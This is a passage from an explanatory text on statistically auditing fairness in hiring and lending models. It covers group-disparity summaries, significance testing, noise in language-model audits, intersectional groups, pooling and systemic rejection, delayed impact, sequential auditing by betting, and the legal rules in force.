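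Some of these summaries also depend on group size, while others don't. If group D had only 100 applicants, Model X's largest gap would still be 20 points. But the average distance, weighted by group size, would fall from 7.5 points to 1.2, and the index would fall from 0.012 to 0.002, even though each applicant in D would still have a 40% chance.

Speicher and colleagues defend weighting groups by size with an example in which 70% of unqualified people belong to one group and 30% to another. A model with false positive rates of 80% in the large group and 60% in the small one scores 0.06 on their index. Swapping the two rates lowers the score to 0.04, because the group with the smaller benefit is now the smaller one. Weighting by size is reasonable for measuring total inequality, but it makes mistreatment of a minority count for less. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and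 colleagues (2017) multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, which has the same drawback. By this measure, Group D would score 3.75 points with 1,000 applicants and 0.6 with 100.

No summary is right for every purpose. An auditor who publishes each group's rate and size lets readers calculate whichever one they prefer.

### Sampling error with two groups

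The *two-proportion z-test* compares the gap between two selection rates with the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (rate in A − rate in B) / √(r × (1 − r) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here r is the selection rate of both groups combined, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in groups A and B. If the model treats both groups alike, z falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

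The award pool has rates of 50% and 38%, so r is 44%. With 1,000 people in each group, the denominator is 0.022 and z is about 5.4, which chance would almost never produce. With 50 people in each group, the denominator is 0.099 and z is 1.2. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time. The 12-point gap becomes significant at about 130 people per group.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is fair. With 50 people per group, the data are compatible with anything from a 7-point advantage for B to a 31-point advantage for A.

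Auditors often flag any gap above a fixed size without testing whether it could be due to chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, tested a 10-point cut-off on models trained on the COMPAS and Adult data, randomly splitting each dataset 20 times. For some small groups, the cut-off flagged gaps that were too uncertain to support any conclusion. The gap for one small COMPAS group exceeded the cut-off in about half of the splits. For a large Adult group, the cut-off missed a statistically significant gap of less than 10 points.

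One proposal is to call a model unfair to a group when the gap is statistically significant. But significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. With a million people in each group and rates near 50%, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would count as unfair. An auditor needs both the size of the gap and its margin of error.

Some groups are too small for any test. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before even rejecting all of them is statistically significant, because 35 people who each have a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time. This matters for hiring, where most applicants are rejected.

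### Why the largest gap grows with the number of groups

Adding a group can widen the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates, but can't narrow it. Suppose a model has the same 44% chance of approving anyone, and each group has 50 people. The highest and lowest rates will differ by about 8 points on average with two groups and about 18 points with six.

When there is no bias, an auditor who uses the ordinary z-test to compare the highest and lowest rates among six equal-sized groups will still find a "significant" gap 37% of the time. Raising the cut-off for z from 1.96 to about 2.85 reduces this to 5%.

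Other summaries are too high for similar reasons. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of condensing many groups into one number, including the largest gap, the average distance and the inequality index. In simulations, all six overstated the true differences, and the error grew when the same number of people were divided into more groups. A company could wrongly conclude that its model discriminates more by language than by age because it recorded more languages than age groups.

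Lum and colleagues offer a correction for one summary, the variance of the groups' rates:

Corrected variance = variance of the observed rates − average squared standard error of those rates

A standard error is the typical distance between a group's observed rate and its true rate. If 100 groups of 50 people all have a true rate of 80%, each group's standard error is 5.7 percentage points. The observed rates will vary by about that much by chance, and the correction removes this variation.

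A common way to calculate margins of error is the *bootstrap*, which draws new samples from the existing data many times and recalculates the result each time. This resampling adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the data. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true value of zero, even with the correction above. After they subtracted both layers of noise, the intervals included zero more than 99% of the time.

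One experiment compared true positive rates across five races and eight age groups for a model trained on the Adult dataset. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age. After the correction for both layers, the intervals included zero.

### Call-to-call noise in matched sets

The copies in a matched set describe the same applicant, so chance differences between applicants can't cause gaps between groups. The remaining source of chance is that a model may score the same input differently from one call to the next, and how often this happens varies greatly between models. *AgentFairBench* (June 2026, later revised), which tests models with matched files, measured how often the same input got the same score again. Llama 3.1 8B, with its temperature set to zero, repeated its score for 97% of inputs. For the Claude models, whose temperature the researchers couldn't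 control, the figure was 56% for Fable, 45% for Sonnet and 35% for Haiku. Raising Llama's temperature to 1 cut its repeat rate on hiring files to 27%.

Multiple-choice answers can vary less between runs than scores do. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026) asked six models 448 questions, 20 times each, at temperature 1. On average, Gemma 3 gave its most frequent answer in 99.7% of the runs, while the older Llama 3 8B did so in 73%.

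This noise makes differences between copies more common as the number of copies grows. Suppose a model approves a certain file with probability π on each call, whatever name is on it. With k copies, the probability that all of them get a yes is π^k, and the probability that all get a no is (1 − π)^k. In every other case, at least two copies get different answers, so:

P(answers differ somewhere) = 1 − π^k − (1 − π)^k

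The table shows this probability for two values of π. The last column shows how the average gap between the highest and lowest scores grows if the noise in the scores follows a bell curve.

| Copies of the file | Answers differ, π = 0.1 | Answers differ, π = 0.5 | Score gap compared with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 27% | 75% | 1.50 |
| 6 | 47% | 97% | 2.25 |
| 10 | 65% | 99.8% | 2.73 |

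At π = 0.1, six copies are 2.6 times as likely as two to get differing answers, even though the name has no effect. An auditor who submitted one file under six names, and measured noise by submitting another file twice, would mistake this factor for bias. An early draft of *AgentFairBench* made this mistake. It compared the score gap among six groups with the difference between two repeated calls, and described the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity, although noise alone would give 2.25.

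The problem doesn't affect the flip rate for a pair of groups chosen in advance, because comparing the pair and repeating a call both involve two answers. It does arise if the auditor checks all 15 pairs and reports the worst. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, there is no call-to-call noise to inflate, so any difference between its answers to the copies must come from the change of name.

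### Measuring noise with the same number of groups

*AgentFairBench* uses two remedies. One is a *noise floor*, the average gap that noise alone would produce among the same number of groups, in this case six. To estimate it, the researchers submit each file several times and record how far the scores fall from their average. They then repeatedly draw six of these deviations at random, scaled to the noise in that file, and average the gaps between the highest and lowest. If names have no effect, the observed gap divided by this floor should be about 1.

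The other remedy is to shuffle the group labels. If names don't matter, any of a candidate's six scores could equally well have gone to any of the six names. A computer reassigns the labels at random within each matched set, averages the scores for each group across all sets, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 shuffles, the researchers check how often this gap was at least as large as the real one. They shuffle within each set because some candidates are stronger than others, and mixing their scores would add differences unrelated to the names.

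The shuffle test has to use the gap between group averages. Shuffling the six scores within a set never changes the highest or lowest score, so a test based on the gap within each set would give the same result for every shuffle.

The two methods can disagree because they detect different patterns. If White men's copies score two points lower for nearly every candidate while repeated calls vary by five points, the gaps within sets barely widen, but the difference still appears in the group averages. If the name matters a lot but favors a different group each time, the gaps within sets are wide and the group averages are nearly equal.

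#### Results for four models

The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from the three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B. The models decided on files about imaginary job candidates, loan applicants and patients, and each file appeared under names suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The prompt had five versions, including ones that told the model to decide directly, to reason first or to simulate a discussion between two reviewers. The main analysis covered 34 combinations of model, task and prompt.

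Six combinations showed a difference by one method or the other, and none by both:

| Combination | Gap divided by noise floor | p-value from shuffling, corrected for 34 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reason first | 1.89 | 0.67 |
| Llama, lending, option to request information | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Sonnet, hiring, decide directly | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Llama, hiring, decide directly | 0.79 | 0.005 |
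| Fable, hiring, simulated discussion | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, simulated discussion | 0.90 | 0.042 |

The first two rows are weak evidence because Llama's decisions vary so little across repeats that its noise floor is close to zero and hard to estimate. The margin of error for the lending result runs from 1.22 to 13.83. No group did consistently better or worse in either row.

The other four rows are better evidence of group bias, because names suggesting White men had the lowest average score in every one, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. When Sonnet decided directly, it approved these names in 24 of 48 calls, compared with 31 of 48 for Black women's names. The impact ratio was 0.77, which is below the four-fifths cut-off, but the two groups differed by only seven approvals.

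The evidence about White men in particular is weaker than the p-values suggest. The shuffle test shows that the labels matter, but not which group is responsible. The researchers wrote the 24 hiring candidates in two batches of 12, and White men's names came last overall in both. They put the chance of this at 1 in 36, but that is right only if they had singled out White men beforehand. The chance that the same group, whichever it is, comes last in both batches is 1 in 6. Each group also had only five names, so the result could reflect those particular names rather than the group.

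The noise floor may be too high in places, which would make real gaps harder to detect. Eleven combinations had ratios reliably below 1, which shouldn't happen if the floor is accurate. The study was also small. With 24 candidates and two calls per copy, the shuffle test had a 66% chance of detecting a shift in one group equal to half the standard deviation of the noise. The researchers recommend 36 candidates and three calls, which would raise the chance to 97%.

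### Combining race and gender

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and White applicants equally, while treating Black women badly. Suppose there are 500 applicants in each combination of race and gender:

| | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.00 for gender and 1.00 for race, but 0.67 for the four combinations of the two. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*. In their more extreme example, the model approves only Black men and White women.

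In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, one Gemini setting lowered the scores of Black men by 6.4 and raised those of Black women by 2.0 for human resources jobs, although the second figure could easily be due to chance. The audit found significant interactions between race and gender in three cases, all involving Gemini, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.04. It covered several chatbots and three kinds of job, so one or two such results would be likely by chance.

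Equality across all combinations of attributes guarantees equality on each attribute, as *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) notes for one ratio-based measure. But splitting groups further tends to make the gap look larger. The rate for Black applicants is an average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so one of those two rates is at or below it and the other is at or above it. The lowest impact ratio can therefore only fall or stay the same when an auditor combines attributes. Speicher and colleagues prove that the between-group index can only rise or stay the same.

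This affects the comparison of hiring models by Anzenberg and colleagues, in which every language model fell below the four-fifths cut-off once the groups combined race and gender. They argue that the rates vary too much between groups to be noise, but that doesn't follow, because small groups' rates vary widely by chance. Measuring how much bias contributes to the low combined ratios would require comparing them with the ratios an unbiased model would produce for groups of the same sizes.

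#### When the groups become too small

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Six attributes with two values each give 64 groups, so a pool of 2,000 applicants has an average of 31 people per group. If the model rejects 90% of applicants, a group of that size is too small to show a significant disadvantage, even if the model rejects everyone in it. Lum and colleagues found that even in the Adult dataset, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

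An auditor can't demand equality for every possible subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. They propose checking only groups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes. Even then, there may be too many groups to check one by one. The researchers prove that finding the worst violation is, in general, as hard as a standard machine-learning problem that has no known fast solution. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, though, and the researchers used them to train models with similar false positive rates across groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime.

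#### When a ratio has no limit

*Differential fairness* extends the impact ratio to any number of combined groups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) introduced it with a sliding scale, ε, in place of the four-fifths cut-off. For every pair of groups i and j, and for both yes and no answers:

e^(−ε) ≤ P(answer | i) / P(answer | j) ≤ e^ε

The model's score is the smallest ε that satisfies this, and a score of zero means the groups' rates are equal. In the example with rates of 60% and 40%, ε is ln(60/40) = 0.41. An impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of 0.22 for yes answers.

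The measure protects small groups as much as large ones, but *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) warns that combined groups often have too little data to estimate it. If one group of 20 people happens to get no yes answers and another group gets some, the ratio is zero and ε is infinite.

Boufaied and colleagues encountered this problem in April 2026 with BBQ questions about people who differed in both race and gender, or in both race and social class. They counted an answer as favorable if it went against the stereotype, for example if a model was asked who had stolen something and named the person not stereotyped as a thief. Most models correctly answered "unknown" when a question didn't contain enough information, so favorable answers were rare. On the questions about race and class, ε was infinite for five of the six models.

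The exception was Llama 3, which had a finite ε of 1.09 because it wrongly named people often enough for every group to get some favorable answers. Ranking the models by ε would have put Llama 3 first, even though it was the least accurate, correctly answering "unknown" only 46% of the time, compared with 82% to 91% for the others.

Boufaied and colleagues also used Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure, which stayed between 0 and 0.03 for every model. They describe this as low disparity, but the measure could hardly have been higher with so many groups. The questions cover up to 30 combinations of ethnicity and gender. If all 30 were equally common and half of all answers were favorable, a group that never got a favorable answer would score only 0.5 × 1/30, or 0.017.

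Ferrara and colleagues recommend a method for small groups that avoids infinite ratios. It first assumes that every selection rate is equally likely, then updates this with the data, which amounts to adding one yes and one no to each group's count. A group with 0 yes decisions out of 20 then has an estimated rate of 1/22, or about 5%, with a 95% range from 0.1% to 16%. If everyone else's rate is 10%, the group may be no worse off than the rest.

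## What changes when decisions are pooled across jobs or fall repeatedly on the same people?

A hiring vendor's model may screen applicants for hundreds of jobs. If an auditor pools the model's decisions across jobs, the total can hide a gap between groups that exists in every job, or show one that exists in none. Totals also leave out what happens to one person who applies many times.

### How pooling hides or creates a gap

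Suppose groups A and B each send 100 applications to each of two jobs. Job X favors A and job Y favors B:

| | Job X | Job Y | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Group B selected | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Both jobs fall well below the four-fifths cut-off, but in opposite directions, so the pooled rates are equal.

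Now suppose that each job treats the groups identically, but X takes 80% of its applicants and Y takes 20%. Group A applies mostly to X and group B mostly to Y:

| | Job X | Job Y | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 of 100 (68%) |
| Group B selected | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 of 100 (32%) |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The pooled ratio of 0.47 looks like severe discrimination, although neither job has a gap. Pooling can even reverse the direction of a gap, which statisticians call *Simpson's paradox*. If B's selection rate were 5 points higher than A's in both jobs, B's pooled rate would still be only 37%, against 68% for A.

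The pooled gap has two parts, much like the split between error rates and base rates:

Pooled gap = sum over jobs of [A's share of applications × (A's rate − B's rate)] + sum over jobs of [(A's share − B's share) × B's rate]

"Share" means the proportion of a group's applications that go to the job. The first part comes from unequal treatment within jobs, and the second from where people apply. In the first example, the within-job gaps of +30 and −30 points cancel. In the second example, both within-job gaps are zero, so the whole 36-point gap comes from where people apply.

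Checking each job separately is a form of conditional parity, with the job as the stated factor, and has the same weakness. If an employer advertised the easier job mainly to group A, both jobs would still pass the check.

### Four million applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking in real decisions. The study covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

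The pymetrics system, which is not a language model, has applicants play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who score above 0.5 get a recommendation, and the others are unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

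The researchers tested a position for a racial group if at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact when the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant in a z-test corrected for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to them |
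|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

When all the vendor's decisions are pooled, the lowest impact ratio is 0.90, for Black applicants, so the vendor passes the four-fifths rule. But a quarter of Black applicants' applications (39,986) went to positions that fail the rule. If those positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, another 11,513 of these applications would have gone forward, so the average gap was about 29 percentage points. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 29,320 applications for Asian applicants.

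Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of this. Only architecture and engineering had average impact ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from just 8 and 10 positions.

Chance is unlikely to explain the results for Black applicants. The procedure does exaggerate gaps, because it compares each group with whichever group did best, and the correction for testing many positions doesn't fix that. But it flagged only six positions for Hispanic applicants, even though there were almost as many of them and the researchers tested almost as many positions for them.

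About 60% of applicants gave no race, and more than half of the positions had too few applicants who identified as Black to be tested. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result. This is probably right for the number of people affected, but the 10.6% could be too high or too low, because the untested positions may differ from the tested ones. The gaps could also be different at a stricter cut-off, which some employers create by dividing the recommended applicants further, for example into "recommend" and "highly recommend".

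Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary of the study, concludes that these tools increase racial bias, but the study has no data on how the same employers would have chosen without them. The summary also reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions. The correct figure is 30.7%, and 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions.

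### Being rejected everywhere

Bommasani and colleagues also followed individual applicants across positions. They call it *systemic rejection* when the algorithm recommends an applicant for none of the positions they applied to.

Some people will be unlucky every time even if the decisions have nothing to do with each other. If the positions' selection rates are s₁, s₂, … s_k, and the decisions are independent:

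P(rejected everywhere) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_k)

The *independence baseline* is the share of people who would be rejected from every position they applied to if the decisions were independent. On average, pymetrics declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate, the baseline would be 3% for people who applied to four positions and 0.02% for people who applied to ten. The observed rates were 10% and 4%. The researchers also calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own selection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

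The 4% represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is much more reliable, because 35,712 people sent that many. 84% of applicants applied only once, so this vendor's data contain no repeated decisions about them.

One reason for the excess is that pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Models that weight the same results similarly will make similar decisions. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, though few people applied to two companies that shared one.

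#### Why selection rates miss it

Suppose ten jobs each select half of group A and half of group B. In group A, a new random half is selected each time, so about 0.1% of people get ten rejections. In group B, the same half is selected every time, so 50% get ten rejections. The impact ratio is 1.00 in every job and overall, and true positive rates can also be equal in every job. To see the difference, an auditor has to link each person's results across employers, then compare the share of each group that was never selected.

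#### What the excess over the baseline means

More systemic rejection than the baseline predicts doesn't prove the algorithm is wrong about anyone. Suppose half of all applicants face a 60% chance of rejection at each job because they are less qualified, and the other half face a 20% chance. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the independence baseline for being rejected from all ten jobs is 0.01%. But even if ten employers judge applicants separately, 0.3% will be rejected from all ten, about 29 times the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they couldn't separate the effect of differing qualifications from that of shared mistakes.

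They did compare their results with the field experiment mentioned earlier, in which 108 large US employers received fictitious applications. There, the baseline fitted well:

| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Rejected everywhere | Independence baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 318 | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 124 | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.9% | 1.6% |

The employers in the experiment turned down about 76% of applications, compared with 42% in the pymetrics data. Yet similar shares of applicants who applied ten times were rejected all ten times, 4% in the pymetrics data and 3.2% in the experiment.

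Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. The experiment supports that only weakly, because its designers made the fictitious résumés about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ways that many employers notice, so independent employers could also reject some of them repeatedly. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to employers that use different vendors.

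#### Would applying more widely help?

Algorithms can score people for jobs they never applied to, so the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through its other models. They got results for 939 people and 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 of the models.

Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers drew random sets of positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually chosen. People needed 25 applications before the chance of getting no recommendation fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even a recommendation only means that a recruiter may look at the application.

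### Ten language models and one applicant

Employers that buy hiring tools from different vendors may still get similar decisions if the underlying language models agree. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models from different developers. They gave each model a vacancy and two fictitious candidates, and had it choose one for an interview. One candidate appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of Black or White, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. They ran each comparison 20 times, with the candidates in both orders.

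A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The two candidates came from the same pool of possible profiles, so each should win about half of all comparisons. If the models decided independently, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% before post-training and 17.3% after.

Most of this increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications. The candidates' fit with the vacancy, measured by skills, job titles and degrees, explained 9.3% of the variation in decisions before post-training and 16.5% afterward. When one candidate is clearly weaker, good models should all choose the other.

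Qualifications can't explain the differences between versions of the same candidate, though. After post-training, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight versions, averaging 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. All ten post-trained models favored the younger candidates, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. A model with a small bias can thus contribute to a larger gap in exclusion rates if the other models are biased in the same direction.

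The test signaled age through the graduation date. An earlier date on an otherwise unchanged profile might also suggest a stalled career, so age may not be the whole explanation. Exclusion in the study is also narrower than being rejected everywhere in a job search, because all ten models judged the same vacancy with the same rival, whereas a real applicant faces different competitors each time.

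### How decisions change later pools

A yes/no decision can also change a person's chances next time. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether fairness requirements help a disadvantaged group in the long run. In their model, a bank lends to people above a credit-score threshold. Borrowers who repay gain points, those who default lose points, and rejected applicants' scores stay the same.

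Their simulation used a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. If someone repays with probability ρ, the expected change from getting a loan is:

Expected change = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is positive when ρ is above 67%. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable only when ρ is above 80%. On average, people with ρ between 67% and 80% would benefit from loans that the bank doesn't want to make, while those below 67% would be worse off with a loan.

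Here is an invented group of 1,000 people, in which 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have 75%, 300 have 60% and 300 have 40%. The bank always lends to the safest first:

| Share of the group given loans | Repayment chance of the riskiest borrowers | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (most profitable) | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +14.3 |
| 70% | 60% | +9.8 |
| 100% | 40% | −8.3 |

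Liu and colleagues call this relationship the *outcome curve*. A fairness requirement that raises lending a little helps the group. If it raises lending further, the group benefits less than it would under pure profit-seeking, and if it raises lending too far, it harms the group.

Under demographic parity, the bank approves the same share of applicants from each group and picks the share that earns it the most overall. If the disadvantaged group is small, that share ends up close to the one that suits the larger group. If the larger group also has much better credit, the share may be far too high for the smaller group.

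Equal opportunity can also lead to too many loans, but it can instead reduce lending to a disadvantaged group. If that group contains a few very safe borrowers and many risky ones, a profit-seeking bank may already approve a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's. Equalizing true positive rates then means lending less to the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that already has the lower lending rate, but neither criterion is better in every case.

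Liu and colleagues applied the model to about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default lost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black people. Equal opportunity had about the same effect as maximizing profit, and neither lowered the average. When a default lost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank lent so cautiously that even demographic parity did not lower it.

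These results depend on the assumed score changes of 75 and 150 points. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 75 points, borrowers would gain on average whenever they had a better than even chance of repaying, and far fewer loans would count as harmful. The model also leaves out the benefits of what a loan pays for, such as a house or a degree, and any harm from being rejected. Liu and colleagues also show that fairness requirements do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays. The study still refutes the assumption that equalizing a rate must help the group with the lower one, but it doesn't establish that demographic parity harms borrowers in practice.

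Changes in scores affect later measurements of unfairness. If a group's scores fall because fewer of its members can repay, its base rate is lower in the next pool. The same model, with the same error rates, will then have a larger selection gap.

A lender that can predict how loans affect borrowers can use those predictions to set its approval rates. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the rate that raises the disadvantaged group's average credit score the most, within a limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training method that keeps the probability of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect below a level the user chooses. Both approaches need good evidence about what happens to people after a decision.

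### When a model remembers its earlier decisions

A language model that handles each applicant in a separate call can't learn from earlier applicants. But an agent may keep its past decisions and their results in its context and use them in later decisions.

*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The player fills 40 jobs in an imaginary city. For each job, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and learns whether the hire succeeded before filling the next. The jobs fall into four types, with doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor as examples. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in any job, but the player doesn't know this.

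The researchers measured how concentrated each group was in particular types of job. On their *stratification index*, 0 means each group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 means each group gets only one type.

| Who chose | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| Human players | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
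| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which rarely divide evenly. Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors, even though newer models usually do better on tests of existing stereotypes.

In most cases, a group's typical job varied from run to run about as much as it did with human players. This suggests that early successes shaped the models' assignments, rather than prior associations with the invented names. Claude Sonnet 4 may be an exception. When it answered directly, its assignments were noticeably more alike across runs, so the names or the order of the options may have influenced them.

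Sticking with an early success was consistent with the players' instructions to maximize successful hires. Every applicant was equally likely to succeed, so sorting the groups did not lower the expected number. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, the models tried more alternatives and sorted the groups less, though most still sorted them more than chance would. Raising the temperature made little difference. Telling the models that diversity was part of the goal reduced sorting the most.

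Some of the usual audits would miss this behavior. If each group got ten of the 40 jobs, all four would have a selection rate of 25% and the pooled impact ratio would be 1.00, even if every doctor were a Tufa and every janitor a Weki. A matched test that starts each call with an empty context would also miss it, because the preference doesn't exist until the agent has made some decisions. To detect it, an auditor would have to run the agent through many complete sequences, vary which group succeeds first, and compare the groups job by job.

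Real agents can carry information between sessions as well. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, warn that the memory that lets a recruitment agent adapt to its user also introduces a risk of bias. *Memories That Discriminate* traces bias to how the agent interprets what it has stored. The model's safeguards may not catch a biased reading of a note that contains no openly stereotyped phrase. For example, an agent might record that a manager disliked three candidates, all women returning from a career break, and start marking down similar candidates without mentioning gender.

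### Monitoring decisions as they arrive

One audit before launch isn't enough, because pools, models and stored memories change. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a lender that must continually maintain fairness because its applicants change with the economy.

But repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model treats two groups alike, and an auditor runs a z-test on each month's decisions with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the auditor instead tests all the decisions accumulated so far, the chance is lower but still reaches about 19% after ten evenly spaced checks, and it keeps rising as the checks continue.

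*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) solves this by imagining a gambler who doubts that the model is fair and bets on each new result. In a simple version, she starts with $1 and looks at one applicant from each group at a time:

New wealth = old wealth × (1 + λd)

Here d is 1 if only A's applicant gets a yes, −1 if only B's does, and 0 if both get the same answer. λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of her money she bets on A. If the two groups have the same chance of a yes, the bet is fair and she can't expect to profit. The probability that her wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long she plays and however often she checks. So the auditor can raise the alarm as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole audit.

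In the award pool, with selection rates of 50% and 38%, the auditor's best bet is 24% of her money each time, and she would typically reach $20 after about 200 pairs. In practice, detection would take longer because she would have to learn the best bet from earlier pairs and split her money between betting on A and betting on B. A single z-test needs only about 130 people per group, as mentioned earlier, but she has to run it just once, at a time fixed in advance.

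The two applicants in each pair should be applying for the same job. If the gambler paired applicants without regard to job, she could get rich on the second pooling example, even though both jobs in it treat the groups identically.

With enough decisions, she would also detect a gap too small to matter. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) therefore tests whether the gap exceeds a stated tolerance. The gambler can do the same by subtracting the tolerance from d. With a tolerance of 5 points, she would need about 600 pairs to show that the award pool's 12-point gap was too large. An auditor may also have access to a model's scores, but according to the same paper, tests on scores are only stand-ins for exact tests of the yes/no decisions.

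If the gambler loses money during a year in which the model is fair, and an update then makes the model biased, she has to win back her losses before the alarm can sound. The auditor can instead start a new gambler with $1 each month, and raise the alarm if any of the year's 12 gamblers reaches $240. The total risk of a false alarm is still at most 5%, because 12 × 1/240 = 1/20.

The method also works for true positive rates if the auditor pairs only qualified applicants, but those alarms will come late because the auditor must wait to learn who was qualified. In the credit data that Liu and colleagues used, it took 18 to 24 months to establish whether someone had defaulted.

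## Which measure do law and ethics ask for?

American employment law starts from selection rates, but a gap only opens a case and doesn't prove discrimination. Philosophers have argued mostly about error rates and calibration. These were the main rules for hiring software in early December 2026:

| Rule | Measure | Pass mark | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Title VII (1964) | Statistically significant gap caused by a specific practice | None | In force, but federal agencies no longer pursue such cases |
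| US four-fifths guideline (1978) | Impact ratio | 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Rescission under way |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Impact ratio, from selection rates or scoring rates | None | In force |
| California employment rules | None prescribed, but bias tests count as evidence | None | In force since October 2025 |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | None prescribed, but providers must check their data for bias | None | Postponement from August 2026 to December 2027 agreed |

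### What a low impact ratio proves

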